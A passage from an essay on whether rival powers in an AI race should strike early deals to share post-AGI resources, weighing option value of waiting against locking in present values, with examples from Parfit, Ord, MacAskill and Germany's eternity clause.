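Suppose North's chance is 0.8 today, which makes the surplus 8,409. Tomorrow's news is equally likely to move that chance to 0.7 or 0.9. The surplus would rise to 9,353 at 0.7 and fall to 6,016 at 0.9, for an average of 7,685.

Waiting can still benefit the stronger side. If North and East always halve the surplus, North would get 5,789 units by signing today. By waiting, it would get either 5,308 or 6,989, and North values an even chance of each as much as a guaranteed 6,091, so it would rather wait. East would get 4,211 units today but values the gamble of waiting at only 3,759. Moorhouse's solution is for East to give North part of its share in return for signing early. If East gives up 350 units, North gets 6,139 and East keeps 3,861, so both do better than by waiting.

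The fall in the surplus overstates how much the two sides lose by waiting. Suppose the odds are even today and next year's news will make one side or the other a 90 per cent favourite. The surplus will drop from 9,800 to 6,016, but the two can still make a deal then. If they split the surplus equally, the favourite will get 6,989 units and the other side 3,011. Today, when neither side knows which it will be, that prospect is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 4,587 units, only 8 per cent less than the 5,000 each could have by dealing now. The loss would be 59 per cent if the news made one side a 99 per cent favourite, and 98 per cent if they waited until one side had won.

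Most of the loss therefore comes near the end of the race. In the model, both powers have a strong reason to sign before either is close to winning, but a much weaker reason to sign this year instead of next. The reason to sign this year becomes stronger if a breakthrough could suddenly change the odds, or if neither side can tell how near the end is.

### If the parties don't mind risk

The large surplus depends on how much the two sides dislike risk. If they valued resources by their square root, as in the coin toss, the surplus at even odds would be about 4,900 instead of 9,800. If their utility were linear, so that twice the resources were always twice as good, it would disappear. At even odds, each side would want at least 5,000.5 units, and at any odds their demands would add up to 10,001, one more than a deal could provide. (The extra unit is the one that the loser of a race gets to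 keep.)

Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) gives a similar example, in which one faction wants to turn the universe into paperclips and a rival wants staples. If both are indifferent to risk and the first has a two-thirds chance of winning a fight, neither has reason to prefer a guaranteed split of two-thirds to one-third. Some parties would prefer to fight. Someone who believes that a brain twice as large is four times as valuable would value half the universe at only a quarter of the whole, so they would rather have an even chance at everything. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

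The surplus returns if conflict destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose the race wastes a tenth of the prize, and the winner gets 9,000 units instead of 10,000. Two powers with linear utility would then demand 9,001 units between them, leaving a surplus of 999. Fearon made this argument about war. He also observed that two risk-averse leaders would have something to bargain over even if war destroyed nothing, which is the case Moorhouse models.

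The two sources of surplus have different implications for timing. The 999 units are there whether North's chance of winning is 0.5 or 0.99, so they don't depend on uncertainty about the winner. Two powers that only want to avoid destruction can settle at any time before it starts. If the race wastes resources every year, they should stop it as soon as they can, but that would be just as true if everyone already knew who would win. The argument that a deal must come early, while the winner is still unknown, applies only to parties that dislike risk.

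National leaders probably do. Fearon compares a leader who enjoys such gambles to a compulsive gambler, who will eventually lose the state, and he can think of few real examples, possibly including Hitler. But an attitude that makes sense for today's territory may not carry over to the resources of a galaxy. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that extremely rich people tend to satisfy their ordinary wants first and spend the rest on whatever they can never have enough of, which could be happy people in existence or shrines to themselves. Someone who wants as many of either as possible would value the last galaxy about as much as the first. Moorhouse's model therefore fits leaders who mainly fear losing everything better than it fits those with unlimited ambitions.

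### If the parties disagree about the race

Moorhouse also assumes that both sides agree on *p*. If each is too optimistic about its own chances, their demands may add up to more than the whole prize. Two sides that strongly dislike risk can be quite overconfident and still reach a deal. If North and East each believe they have a 90 per cent chance of winning, each will demand 3,981 units, leaving 2,038 over. If each believes it has a 95 per cent chance, their demands will total 12,619 units and no deal is possible. Parties with linear utility have much less room for error. Even if a race would waste a tenth of the prize, they would fail to agree once each put its own chance above about 56 per cent.

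Fearon suggests that opposing leaders might disagree about their chances of winning a war because of patriotic feeling, because war is too complicated to predict, or because each has secret information. Only secret information can explain a disagreement between perfectly rational leaders, since they would reach the same estimate if they knew the same things. AI rivals would have plenty of it, because each would know much more about its own unreleased systems than about the other's.

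Delay can help when beliefs differ. Hatchondo describes an economy in which the rich, who can bear the risk, would normally buy a risky asset from the poor. But the poor infer from their own low income that many others are also poor and want to sell. They conclude that the asset must be promising to fetch its current price, so they keep it. Better information brings beliefs closer, and this can increase trade by more than the Hirshleifer effect reduces it. The same could happen with North and East. If each puts its own chance at 95 per cent, they cannot agree today. If next year's evidence persuades both that North's chance is 80 per cent, they will have a surplus of 8,409 to share. Moorhouse's proof that the surplus shrinks on average doesn't cover this case, because it assumes they start with a shared estimate.

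Even a side that doubts the race would have a winner has reason to insure against losing, as long as it sees a small chance of a decisive victory. If both sides were sure that they would stay level and end up with 5,000 units each, they would have nothing to insure against. But if both put the chance of a decisive victory at one in ten, with either side equally likely to win, a guaranteed 3,381 units would be as good to each as going without a deal, and the surplus would be about 3,240.

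A deal becomes much harder when only one side has doubts. Suppose East expects a stalemate that leaves it with 5,000 units, while North thinks it has a 95 per cent chance of winning everything. East won't accept less than 5,000 and North won't accept less than 6,310. East might change its mind if it saw North pulling ahead, but by then East's bargaining position would be much worse.

The model also assumes that both sides will keep the deal. A reader of Forethought's shorter version objected that powerful parties have often broken promises they made when they were weaker. Moorhouse accepts that a deal might collapse, but says that one with large enough gains can still be worth the risk. On his numbers, if an even split had a 50 per cent chance of collapsing into the original race, with the odds still even, the deal would be worth as much to each side as 707 guaranteed units, compared with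 100 for racing straight away. But if the deal collapses because North has used the time to secretly build a winning lead, East will no longer have an even chance and could be worse off than with no deal.

### Reasons for outsiders to want a deal

People who don't care which of the two powers wins may still want them to share. Moorhouse notes that a single autocrat would leave people with nowhere else to go, while two systems could compete and learn from each other. *Convergence and Compromise* adds that the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them has the correct moral view.

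Two systems could also engage in moral trade, an exchange that both sides think makes the world better by their own moral standards. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so he starts recycling and she stops littering. On a cosmic scale, people with fairly conventional values might take the Milky Way while total utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies, which would give each group a future close to the best it could imagine. Sometimes both groups could use the same resources. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

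Trades like these are rare today, partly because people can't trust each other to keep their agreements. *Convergence and Compromise* predicts that superintelligence will make "iron-clad contracts" possible and make deals easier to find and negotiate. The same contracts could also enforce threats, and on many moral views, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value.

Tomasik shows that moral differences can produce a surplus even when neither side minds risk. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering of the animals in them. Each side has an even chance of taking control of the future and rates complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for both. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects, so the welfarists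 could remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, choosing the ones the ecologists would miss least. Tomasik estimates that both sides might rate this outcome at about 60.

The stronger side can gain too. In another of Tomasik's examples, the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning. A standard bargaining formula, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34, compared with an expected 80 and 20 from fighting.

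Moral trade works least well between people who agree about what matters but want exclusive control of it. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of two people who value worship above everything else but worship different gods, either of whom could strike a better bargain with an environmentalist. According to the essay, the gains are also likely to be smaller when both sides always want more resources and each has a very particular use for them, since a compromise is unlikely to suit either. These are mostly the same people who gain little from sharing risk. If the correct moral view is one of these that always call for more resources, a division between two powers would protect it less than Tomasik's example suggests.

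The trades can be made later, once people have worked out which galaxies or species matter most to them, as long as they still have something to offer. The loser of a winner-takes-all race would have nothing to offer, so the early agreement only has to ensure that more than one party keeps some resources.

Moorhouse also argues from the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. This gives them a reason to choose rules that are fair to everyone. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if each person wanted the best prospects for themselves on average, they would choose the rules that maximised a weighted sum of everyone's wellbeing. The philosopher John Rawls thought they would be more cautious and choose the rules that were best for whoever ended up worst off.

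Rivals who don't yet know which of them will win are in a somewhat similar position. North might lose, so it has a reason to want reasonable terms for the loser. Once the winner is known, the terms will depend on what each side can threaten and what it would have without a deal. Moorhouse thinks the period before an intelligence explosion could be the last time people share such deep ignorance about questions with such lasting consequences.

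He accepts that the veil is only partial. North and East know who they are and how strong they are, and if North already has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it has much less reason to worry about losing. More seriously, a veil between two governments doesn't protect people outside the negotiations. Behind Harsanyi's veil, each negotiator might turn out to be a citizen of a third country, or someone not yet born. North and East know they are neither, and nothing in the model stops them from dividing the future between themselves. Moorhouse says voluntary deals of this kind improve the prospects of everyone involved and hurt nobody else. But they leave third countries no worse off only if the winner of the race would have given those countries nothing anyway.

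One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* accepted the case for acting early but wanted a different deal. The commenter suggested that, instead of dividing resources, the United States and China should jointly build a superintelligence designed to pursue the good. The commenter thought this was hardly less feasible than Moorhouse's proposal, which might need a jointly built AI system to enforce it anyway. But a single system would lose the advantages of having two, and it would lock in one understanding of the good unless it could correct its own mistakes.

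Another commenter thought that two powers willing to cooperate on superintelligence should agree not to build it until there was broad agreement on how to build it safely. A division of resources has no value to either side if both lose control of their AI systems, and Moorhouse's model leaves out this possibility. A pause would also give the powers more time to negotiate a division. It would help most if the odds stayed roughly the same, since the surplus shrinks only when the odds change.

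### Gains by present values

The model's results depend on what North and East want on the day they sign. The certainty equivalents come from their current attitude to risk, so the surplus is a gain by that standard but may not be one by the values they would hold after more thought.

Moorhouse distinguishes regret about how a deal turned out from regret about having made it at all. A person who insures a house that never burns down has lost money but made no mistake, and both sides of any bet know that one of them will lose. The second kind of regret comes when someone grows wiser and sees that they should never have made the deal, whatever the outcome. For example, a person might sell their claim to future resources because they can't imagine needing more than they have, and later think of many good uses for those resources. Moorhouse regards this second kind of regret as the main objection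 to early deals. He would respond with safeguards, such as caps on how much people can stake and ways to void deals that were clearly unwise when they were made.

Neither the model nor the proof that the surplus shrinks shows how large this second kind of loss might be. The surplus is greatest when the parties know least about who will win, which is usually also when they have had the least time to reflect. The change of values that would do the most damage is also quite likely. People who start out wanting security for themselves may come to care about doing as much good as possible, which would make them less averse to risk.

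That could easily happen to Bob, who paid Annie to insure him against a small future. Before the deal, he had an equal chance of 100 units or 10, an average of 55. Afterwards, he had an equal chance of 70 or 18, an average of 44. The deal suited him because he cared about security. Suppose that, before anyone knows whether the auction will happen, he comes to believe he should use his wealth to help as many people as he can. He also believes each extra unit would help as many people as the last. By his new values, he has given up a fifth of the good he could have expected to do.

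## The case for waiting

Bob would have kept that fifth if he had waited to make the deal until he had worked out what his wealth was for. Some philosophers want civilisation to do similar thinking before it makes its largest decisions, such as who should own other solar systems and which values powerful AI systems should serve. They would postpone anything that later generations couldn't undo, so that people have time to find more of their mistakes.

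### Why present values are probably wrong somewhere

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our own society is probably doing something terrible without knowing it. Almost every other society has, and most of them felt as sure of their values as we do. Two thousand years ago, for example, Romans prided themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they still crucified people and owned slaves. Williams also thinks the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. If today's values are the right ones, his generation is the first to find them obvious, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

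He also argues that a society could be making a dreadful mistake in any of many areas, such as animals, prisons, abortion, war or world poverty. Suppose that, for each of 15 practices, we are 95 per cent confident that it is not a catastrophe, and that these judgements are independent. The chance that we are right about all 15 is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent.

Williams thinks even this estimate is too generous, because a full list would be longer and some possible mistakes exclude each other. For example, punishments can't be both too harsh and too lenient. If all 15 mistakes excluded one another, the chance of having made none would fall to 25 per cent. But if all 15 judgements depended on a single assumption, the chance of being right about everything could be as high as 95 per cent. So Williams's conclusion requires moral mistakes to be mostly separate, as mistakes about animals and mistakes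 about prisons seem to be.

A sceptic might object that Williams condemns the Romans by today's values while doubting those same values. This objection doesn't show that today's values are right, because wrongly condemning the Romans would also be a moral mistake. People who deny that moral facts exist can reject the whole argument, but Williams says he is writing mainly for people who believe in them.

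Neither argument shows that a particular treaty would contain the mistake. A ban on engineered plagues probably wouldn't, but a treaty that permanently settled the legal status of digital minds easily could.

Williams's example of a commitment to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which the United States Congress passed in 1861. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery, and changed the amendment process to prevent anyone from reversing this. Southern states were seceding because they feared abolition, so the amendment might have prevented the Civil War, but too few states ratified it. Williams thinks preventing the war would not have justified the amendment. He says even supporters of slavery should have seen that they might be wrong, and that a disastrous war was better than an irrevocable mistake. Enslaved people, who would have suffered most from the amendment,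 had no part in the negotiations.

In the meantime, he would have us make sacrifices on the scale of a war to speed up moral and scientific progress. He would also save resources for moral emergencies, as governments stockpile for military ones, and make laws easier to change. He doesn't recommend doing as little as possible, because that would fail anyone we have a duty to help and leave our children as ignorant as we are.

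### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), which *What is existential security* quotes at length, the philosopher Toby Ord proposes three phases for humanity's future. People would first reduce the risk of destroying themselves or their prospects until it was low and stayed low. They would then spend a long period, which Ord calls the Long Reflection, working out what they valued, and only afterwards try to achieve it. In a passage that Robin Hanson quotes in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), Ord asks only that people be confident in "the broad shape" of their aims, rather than have a final answer, before each potentially irreversible step, such as redesigning human biology.

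MacAskill suggests that ten billion people might debate these questions for 10,000 years, or perhaps for a million. He says that for a civilisation that could last billions of years, this is like a person spending a few minutes choosing a career. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the interviews in which he developed the idea. He wants people to leave as much open as possible at the start, including the method of moral reasoning, and to commit only to things that look good on almost any view, such as more knowledge and more empathy. He thinks it would be reckless to build an obedient AI and tell it to work out what is right and then do it. AI systems could supply arguments and new experiences while people made the judgements, although people might very gradually hand over more of the judging.

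*What We Owe the Future* also recommends free speech, which would let better ideas spread, and migration between different societies, which would give some evidence of which ones are better to live in. It recommends international rules to prevent any one culture from growing strong enough to conquer the rest.

Some AI alignment researchers apply the same thought to whoever builds the first AGI. They expect that a small group may have to act without the world's permission to prevent a catastrophe, and they consider it essential that this group not leave its "fingerprints" on the future. In their view, the group should end the immediate danger and then leave the larger questions to a process that allows moral growth. It shouldn't settle them itself, or even put them to an immediate worldwide vote, because most people alive today would also be worse off if their current opinions became permanent.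 The plan relies heavily on the group's restraint, because nobody else could make it give up power.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill lists decisions that governments could start postponing now, though he warns that he hasn't examined the ideas deeply and expects many to prove misguided. The clearest case is space. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that captured most of that energy could turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority without fighting anyone. MacAskill would delay large-scale mining and settlement, perhaps through rules that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. A treaty might also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. Few of the officials concerned take such rapid expansion seriously, so it is hard to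 start a discussion, but such a clause may also meet little resistance.

He would also give major new laws and institutions expiry dates, and slow the intelligence explosion, which would postpone many irreversible decisions at once. He recognises that a country that slows down could lose to one that doesn't, and that limits on software are hard to enforce. But he expects American and Chinese leaders to dislike an economy that doubles every six months, since they are already at the top and have little reason to gamble on a new world order. Industrial growth is also easier to observe than software. For example, the United States could pledge to cap how much new power generation it builds each year, and China could make the same pledge.

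### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the basic case for waiting while studying dams and wilderness. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher concluded that when a project might do irreversible damage, an efficient policy will generally restrict it somewhat. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Fisher restates the model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), using a piece of land that its owner can develop now, develop in a second period, or preserve. Development is permanent, and by the second period the owner will know what each use is worth.

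Suppose that in the second period development will be worth 50, while preservation is equally likely to be worth 90 or nothing. Preservation has an average value of 45, so an owner who had to choose today would develop. An owner who waits can preserve the land if it proves to be worth 90 and develop it if it doesn't, for an average of 70. The extra 20 is the option value of waiting. Developing immediately makes sense only if it earns more than 20 in the first period.

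In general, if *D* is the later value of development and *P* that of preservation, then

option value = E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The option value can't be negative, because someone who chooses after learning more can always make the choice they would have made before. It is zero if waiting teaches them nothing. The OECD likewise lists three things that must be present together: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

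A binding commitment has the same structure. Suppose that binding now is worth 100 if present values are right, which has a probability of 0.7, and nothing if they are wrong. It is therefore worth 70 on average. Waiting costs a tenth of all value, but if present values are wrong, people find and correct the error with probability *r*. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (70 + 30*r*) = 63 + 27*r*

The option value is 27*r*, and keeping the option open gives up 7. Waiting is better if *r* is more than about 0.26, so people could miss nearly three out of four errors and waiting would still be the right choice. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this kind of choice as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information arrives. The larger the premium, the higher *r* must be to justify waiting.

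| Share of all value that waiting costs | Value of waiting | Chance of correction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.3 + 29.7*r* | 0.02 |
| 5% | 66.5 + 28.5*r* | 0.12 |
| 10% | 63 + 27*r* | 0.26 |
| 20% | 56 + 24*r* | 0.58 |
| 30% | 49 + 21*r* | 1 |

If waiting would lose more than 30 per cent of what is at stake, it isn't worthwhile even if people are certain to find their mistakes. The limit on an acceptable loss is always the probability that present values are wrong, so the more people doubt their values, the more they should be willing to lose by waiting. If present values had only Williams's 46 per cent chance of being right, a wait that lost a tenth of everything would be worthwhile whenever *r* was above 0.09.

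The example assumes that a future built on mistaken values is worth nothing. If it were worth 50, binding now would be worth 85, and *r* would have to exceed 0.63 for waiting to be better. The case for waiting is therefore stronger when a mistake would ruin almost everything than when it would only make the future somewhat worse.

The size of the premium depends on how safe people are while they wait. MacAskill points out that the stars will burn for a hundred trillion years, so even a million years of delay uses up almost none of the time available. But waiting is this harmless only if no disaster happens in the meantime. At a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe per century, waiting a thousand years would reduce the future's expected value by about a tenth, and waiting 10,000 years would reduce it by 63 per cent. If binding now would have removed that risk, then on the numbers above, waiting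 more than about 3,500 years would be too long. Ord calculates that if the risk starts at 1 per cent per century and falls by a tenth each century, humanity has a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. This is why he puts safety before reflection.

Nobody has reached that kind of safety yet. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, an essay by Felix Stocker, cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk of extinction this century. If a binding agreement would remove all of that risk and a century's delay would remove none of it, *r* would have to be at least 0.47.

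Delay can also remove the chance to make a deal. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that waiting can close a window of opportunity as well as gradually reduce the benefits. In Moorhouse's race, each side lost 8 per cent by waiting until one side was a 90 per cent favourite, which would be worthwhile if *r* were above 0.20. Waiting until one side was a 99 per cent favourite meant a loss of 59 per cent, which no value of *r* could justify.

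None of these calculations gives a value for *r*, and nobody has measured it. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, gives a reason to expect it to be lower than it first appears. Responding to people who wanted to prevent extinction so that wiser descendants could decide what to do about suffering, he argued that thoughtful and modest people would avoid most of the terrible futures anyway if they gained control. He argued that the worst outcomes are likely when such people never gain control, and then nobody uses the option to decide later. So *r* has to be an average over all the futures in which present values are wrong, including those in which the people in charge have no interest in finding out.

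Fisher's owner also has an advantage over a civilisation, because the owner's goals stay the same and nobody else takes over the land. The people who end a long wait may not share the values of those who began it, and their values could be worse. If waiting also carried a one-in-ten chance of replacing right values with wrong ones, *r* would have to be above 0.49 for waiting to be the better choice. People who want to entrench present values think this danger is greater than the danger of locking in a mistake.

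### Whether the world could hold still

Hanson's argument against the long reflection starts from the fact that irreversible change is ordinary. Small choices influence one another, and within a few decades they can add up to changes that people could undo only at enormous cost. Williams describes American towns so spread out that nobody can get around without a car. If private cars had to go, these towns would need almost total rebuilding. They grew that way without any single momentous decision that a period of reflection could have postponed.

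Hanson argues that preventing this sort of change for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Such coordination would amount to a world government. The waiting period would also change the values it was supposed to leave open, since people who grew up in a static world of debate might come to see it as the ideal way to live. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal, and the period might last forever.

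Ord's own proposal is narrower. He thinks humanity could best reach safety with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone, and he would hold back only the boldest steps. Hanson accepts that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. They therefore disagree less about a moratorium on interstellar settlement, which would cover a few large, visible projects, than about a general pause in history. Hanson's objection still applies to changes that come in small steps, such as people letting AI systems make more and more of their decisions. It would be hard to specify in a treaty which of those steps was irreversible.

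*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that stopping growth could also make people worse at thinking. In engineering and commerce, people lose out when they make mistakes and gain when they notice them. Without those incentives, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or because doubters face punishment. In an economy that never grew, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and they would use moral arguments to do it. The essay's historical example is Japan under *sakoku*, its long period of isolation, which produced no great advance that the essay's author knows of. One country's isolation is weak evidence about a world deliberately organised for thinking. The essay also acknowledges that it criticises a harsh version of the plan, since MacAskill never clearly rules out economic growth. But if the essay is even partly right, a stricter pause would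 reduce *r* as well as sacrifice more.

The reflection would also be hard on the people who lived through it. Stocker asks why 500 generations should give up their interests for descendants more distant from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids. He considers whether computers could do all the necessary thinking in a few days. That would remove most of the sacrifice, but somebody would have to build the computers first, and a mistake during that period could be as irreversible as anything the reflection was meant to prevent.

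### A pause is also a commitment

Suppose North and East agree not to claim any resources beyond Earth for fifty years while they think about how to share them. Each could gain by secretly claiming some, just as each could gain by racing, so they would need a device that held both of them to the pause from the first day. Postponing the decision therefore requires as much enforcement as an agreement made now.

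In a passage that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill says that people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He calls this the "lock-in paradox". If people leave everything open, the cultures best at conquest may crowd out the rest.

Stocker thinks the paradox is fatal. Ending the danger of nuclear war might require a world government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and whether to create either is the kind of question the reflection was supposed to consider. Once the reflection had begun, everyone would know that somebody might break it to reach the galaxy first. The more likely this seemed, the less anyone would gain by holding back, so the pause could collapse because people expected it to. He argues that only authoritarian institutions could prevent that. *Long reflection*, an encyclopaedia entry on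 the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a milder conclusion from the same problem. Safety and open options constantly trade off against each other, so treating them as separate stages may be a mistake.

Hanson adds that any body strong enough to promote reflection and restrain competition between nations would be well placed to impose its own values. He thinks competition might also produce a single set of values in the long run, but that a central power would do so much faster.

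To include this danger in the calculation, let *k* be the chance that the pause becomes permanent or that its enforcers seize control, and suppose either outcome is worth nothing. Waiting is then worth (1 − *k*)(63 + 27*r*). If people have an even chance of correcting a mistake, waiting is the worse choice once *k* is above 8.5 per cent. If they are certain to correct it, that threshold rises only to 22 per cent. An enforcer strong enough to hold two great powers back for centuries could easily pose that much risk.

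MacAskill replies that some kinds of lock-in are much better than others. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes him as writing that if lock-in is going to happen either way, people should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory". A reviewer in Prospect similarly would protect broad principles such as reason, reflection and empathy instead of any particular political, sexual or religious morality. Such principles would leave far more room for correction than the Corwin Amendment did, but protecting them isn't neutral. A society that considers some questions settled by revelation would lose something it values and might refuse to sign.

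The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends largely on what happens when the parties can't agree. If the pause continues until everyone consents to end it, Hanson's small group can keep it going indefinitely. If it ends unless everyone consents to renew it, any power that expects to win the race can wait for it to expire. *Why viatopia is important* describes MacAskill's idea of postponing big decisions step by step, through a global constitutional convention that people would keep extending as they found more to consider. Short pauses that need renewal are less likely to become permanent by accident, but they give cheats more expiry dates to prepare for.

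Waiting may even depend on a binding deal at the start. One way Forethought suggests to slow the intelligence explosion is for China to let the United States go through it alone. The United States would then have no rival close behind and could take its time. MacAskill thinks China might agree if it had a credible American commitment to share power and benefits afterwards and to respect Chinese sovereignty. Such a deal could leave most questions about the future open, but the United States would have to keep its promise when it was most able to break it.

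## The case for entrenching present values

Postponing a decision leaves it to people whose values may have become worse. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who fears this about himself. He will inherit vast estates in a few years. As a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He also asks her to promise never to consent. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should treat the man who asks her as his "corrupted later self". In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

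In Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. He worries that his ideals may fade, and the document can be revoked with his wife's consent, so he asks her to promise not to consent even if he later asks her to. Supporters of entrenchment want a whole society to do something similar, by putting its best values beyond the reach of descendants who might abandon them.

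### Promises to an earlier self

Parfit, like Schelling, thinks that whoever receives a promise can normally cancel it. He compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. There are exceptions when something clouds a person's judgement. A smoker who has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes can't cancel the request by begging for one, and Odysseus couldn't release his crew from their orders while he was listening to the Sirens.

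Parfit thinks the Russian's wife could reasonably refuse even if her husband's judgement is clear. He holds that a person's identity over time consists of psychological connections, such as memories and character traits, which can be strong or weak. When they become weak enough, it makes sense to speak of a new self. The wife made her promise to the young man, who no longer exists and so cannot release her, just as a friend who has died cannot release someone from a promise to look after his children.

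Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this reasoning undermines the young man's plan. If the two selves are so separate that the older one can't cancel the promise, then the younger one had no right to sign away the older one's inheritance. Parfit sees some force in the claim that people can bind only their present selves. When he discusses a boy who takes up smoking, he compares future selves to future generations, who have no vote and whose interests need protection. The young Russian likewise gives his older self no say in what happens to his own estate.

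Beck's objection is stronger for whole societies, because later generations really are different people. But it applies mainly to things that would have belonged to them. If the Russian had already inherited the land, he could have handed it over, and his older self would have had no claim to it. Similarly, a generation that frees its slaves deprives its descendants of nothing they had a right to.

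### How to tell corruption from growth

Parfit's story appeals most to readers who prefer the young man's ideals. Suppose instead that a young landowner believes in serfdom, fears that age will soften him, and makes his wife promise never to let him free his serfs. Everything Parfit says about earlier and later selves still applies, but now the older man is wiser. Distinguishing moral progress, which corrects a mistake, from value drift, which doesn't, requires some standard beyond the size of the change.

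One could judge a change in values by how it came about. People have more reason to trust a change that came from argument and experience than one that came from addiction, fear or pressure. But a bad process can have a good result. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives the example of the Mormon Church, which treated polygamy as a religious duty until the United States government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Few of them would want to bring polygamy back because the church gave it up under pressure.

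Another standard for judging values is who gains from them. The middle-aged Russian keeps a fortune if his new opinions prevail, which is a reason to suspect them. But the young man didn't own the land yet, so his generosity hadn't required him to give anything up either.

Both standards need someone to apply them. The wife isn't impartial, because she loves the young man and not the cynic he became. Her connection to the woman who made the promise would also weaken over twenty years, as Beck points out, and on Parfit's account this weakens her obligation to keep it. An AI guardian that periodically reloaded its original self wouldn't have this problem, but it also couldn't grow wiser along with the husband. Nobody in the story consults the peasants, who have the most to lose if she gives in.

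### Germany's eternity clause

Some constitutions contain a political version of the Russian's document. Article 79 of Legislationline's *Basic Law*, an English translation of Germany's constitution, lets two-thirds of each house of parliament amend most of the text. But no majority can pass an amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which cover human dignity and democracy. Germans call this restriction the eternity clause.

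The clause was a response to recent history. In 1933 the German parliament used the Weimar constitution's amendment procedure to give Hitler's government the power to make laws without it. Kommers (2000), in *The Basic Law*, describes the 61 men and four women who wrote the new constitution as working in the shadow of the Third Reich, with a Communist state forming in the east. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009), on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, explains the clause as a reaction to the "creeping erosion or sudden breakdown" of democracy. The court reasoned that parliament has only the powers the people gave it, and that these never included the power to abolish the principles on which the state rests.

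The judges called the protected principles Germany's "constitutional identity". This is similar to the young Russian's view that a person who gives up certain essential ideals is no longer the same person. But the framers had better evidence than he did, because they had seen a democracy destroy itself, while he only suspected that his ideals might fade.

Even so, 65 people under military occupation chose for everyone who would live in Germany after them. Das Parlament, the German parliament's newspaper, notes that the Western occupying powers required parliamentary democracy, individual rights and the rule of law, and that the final text needed their approval. Communist lawyers in East Germany saw the clause as an insurance policy against social progress, and thought such policies usually fail. Most people today would side with the framers, but mainly because they share the framers' values.

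Under Article 146, the Basic Law ceases to apply when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. The Federal Constitutional Court left open whether a new constitution would also have to respect human dignity and equality. The eternity clause therefore binds parliaments but might not bind the people. An AI system that enforced a constitution forever, with no equivalent of Article 146, would entrench values far more deeply than Germany has.

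### An argument that suits any ideology

The framers wanted to stop the Nazis or anyone like them from returning to power. MacAskill observes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that anybody with firm values can reason this way. A democrat might think it "morally reckless" not to lock in democratic values, since a fascist regime might take over later. A fascist would fear liberal democracy or communism in the same way. Opponents can easily act on the same logic, as Mary I and Elizabeth I did in England. Mary had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, her half-sister Elizabeth executed scores of Catholics and outlawed the Mass.

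The calculation from the case for waiting shows why the argument works for everyone. As before, right values make the future worth 100 and wrong ones nothing, and *r* is the chance that later people would correct wrong ones. Let *p* be the probability that present values are right, and *d* the chance that later people would abandon right ones. Ignoring any other costs of waiting, freezing the values is worth 100*p*, and leaving them open is worth

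100 × [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*r*]

Freezing is therefore better whenever *pd* is greater than (1 − *p*)*r*. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of their values should leave them open only if later people are at least 2.3 times as likely to correct a mistake as to make one. For someone who is 99 per cent sure, the threshold is 99 times. With Williams's 46 per cent, leaving values open is better even if later people are slightly more likely to make a mistake than to correct one. By this formula, the case for freezing is strongest for the people who are surest of their values, and they include fanatics as well as people who are right.

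### Whether values have been improving

Past moral progress is the most obvious reason to expect *r* to be larger than *d*. Over the last few centuries, much of the world has abolished slavery, adopted democracy and given women more rights. *Convergence and Compromise* treats this as weak evidence about the future. Modern people absorbed modern values as they grew up, so they would see history as progress towards the right answers whatever values it had produced.

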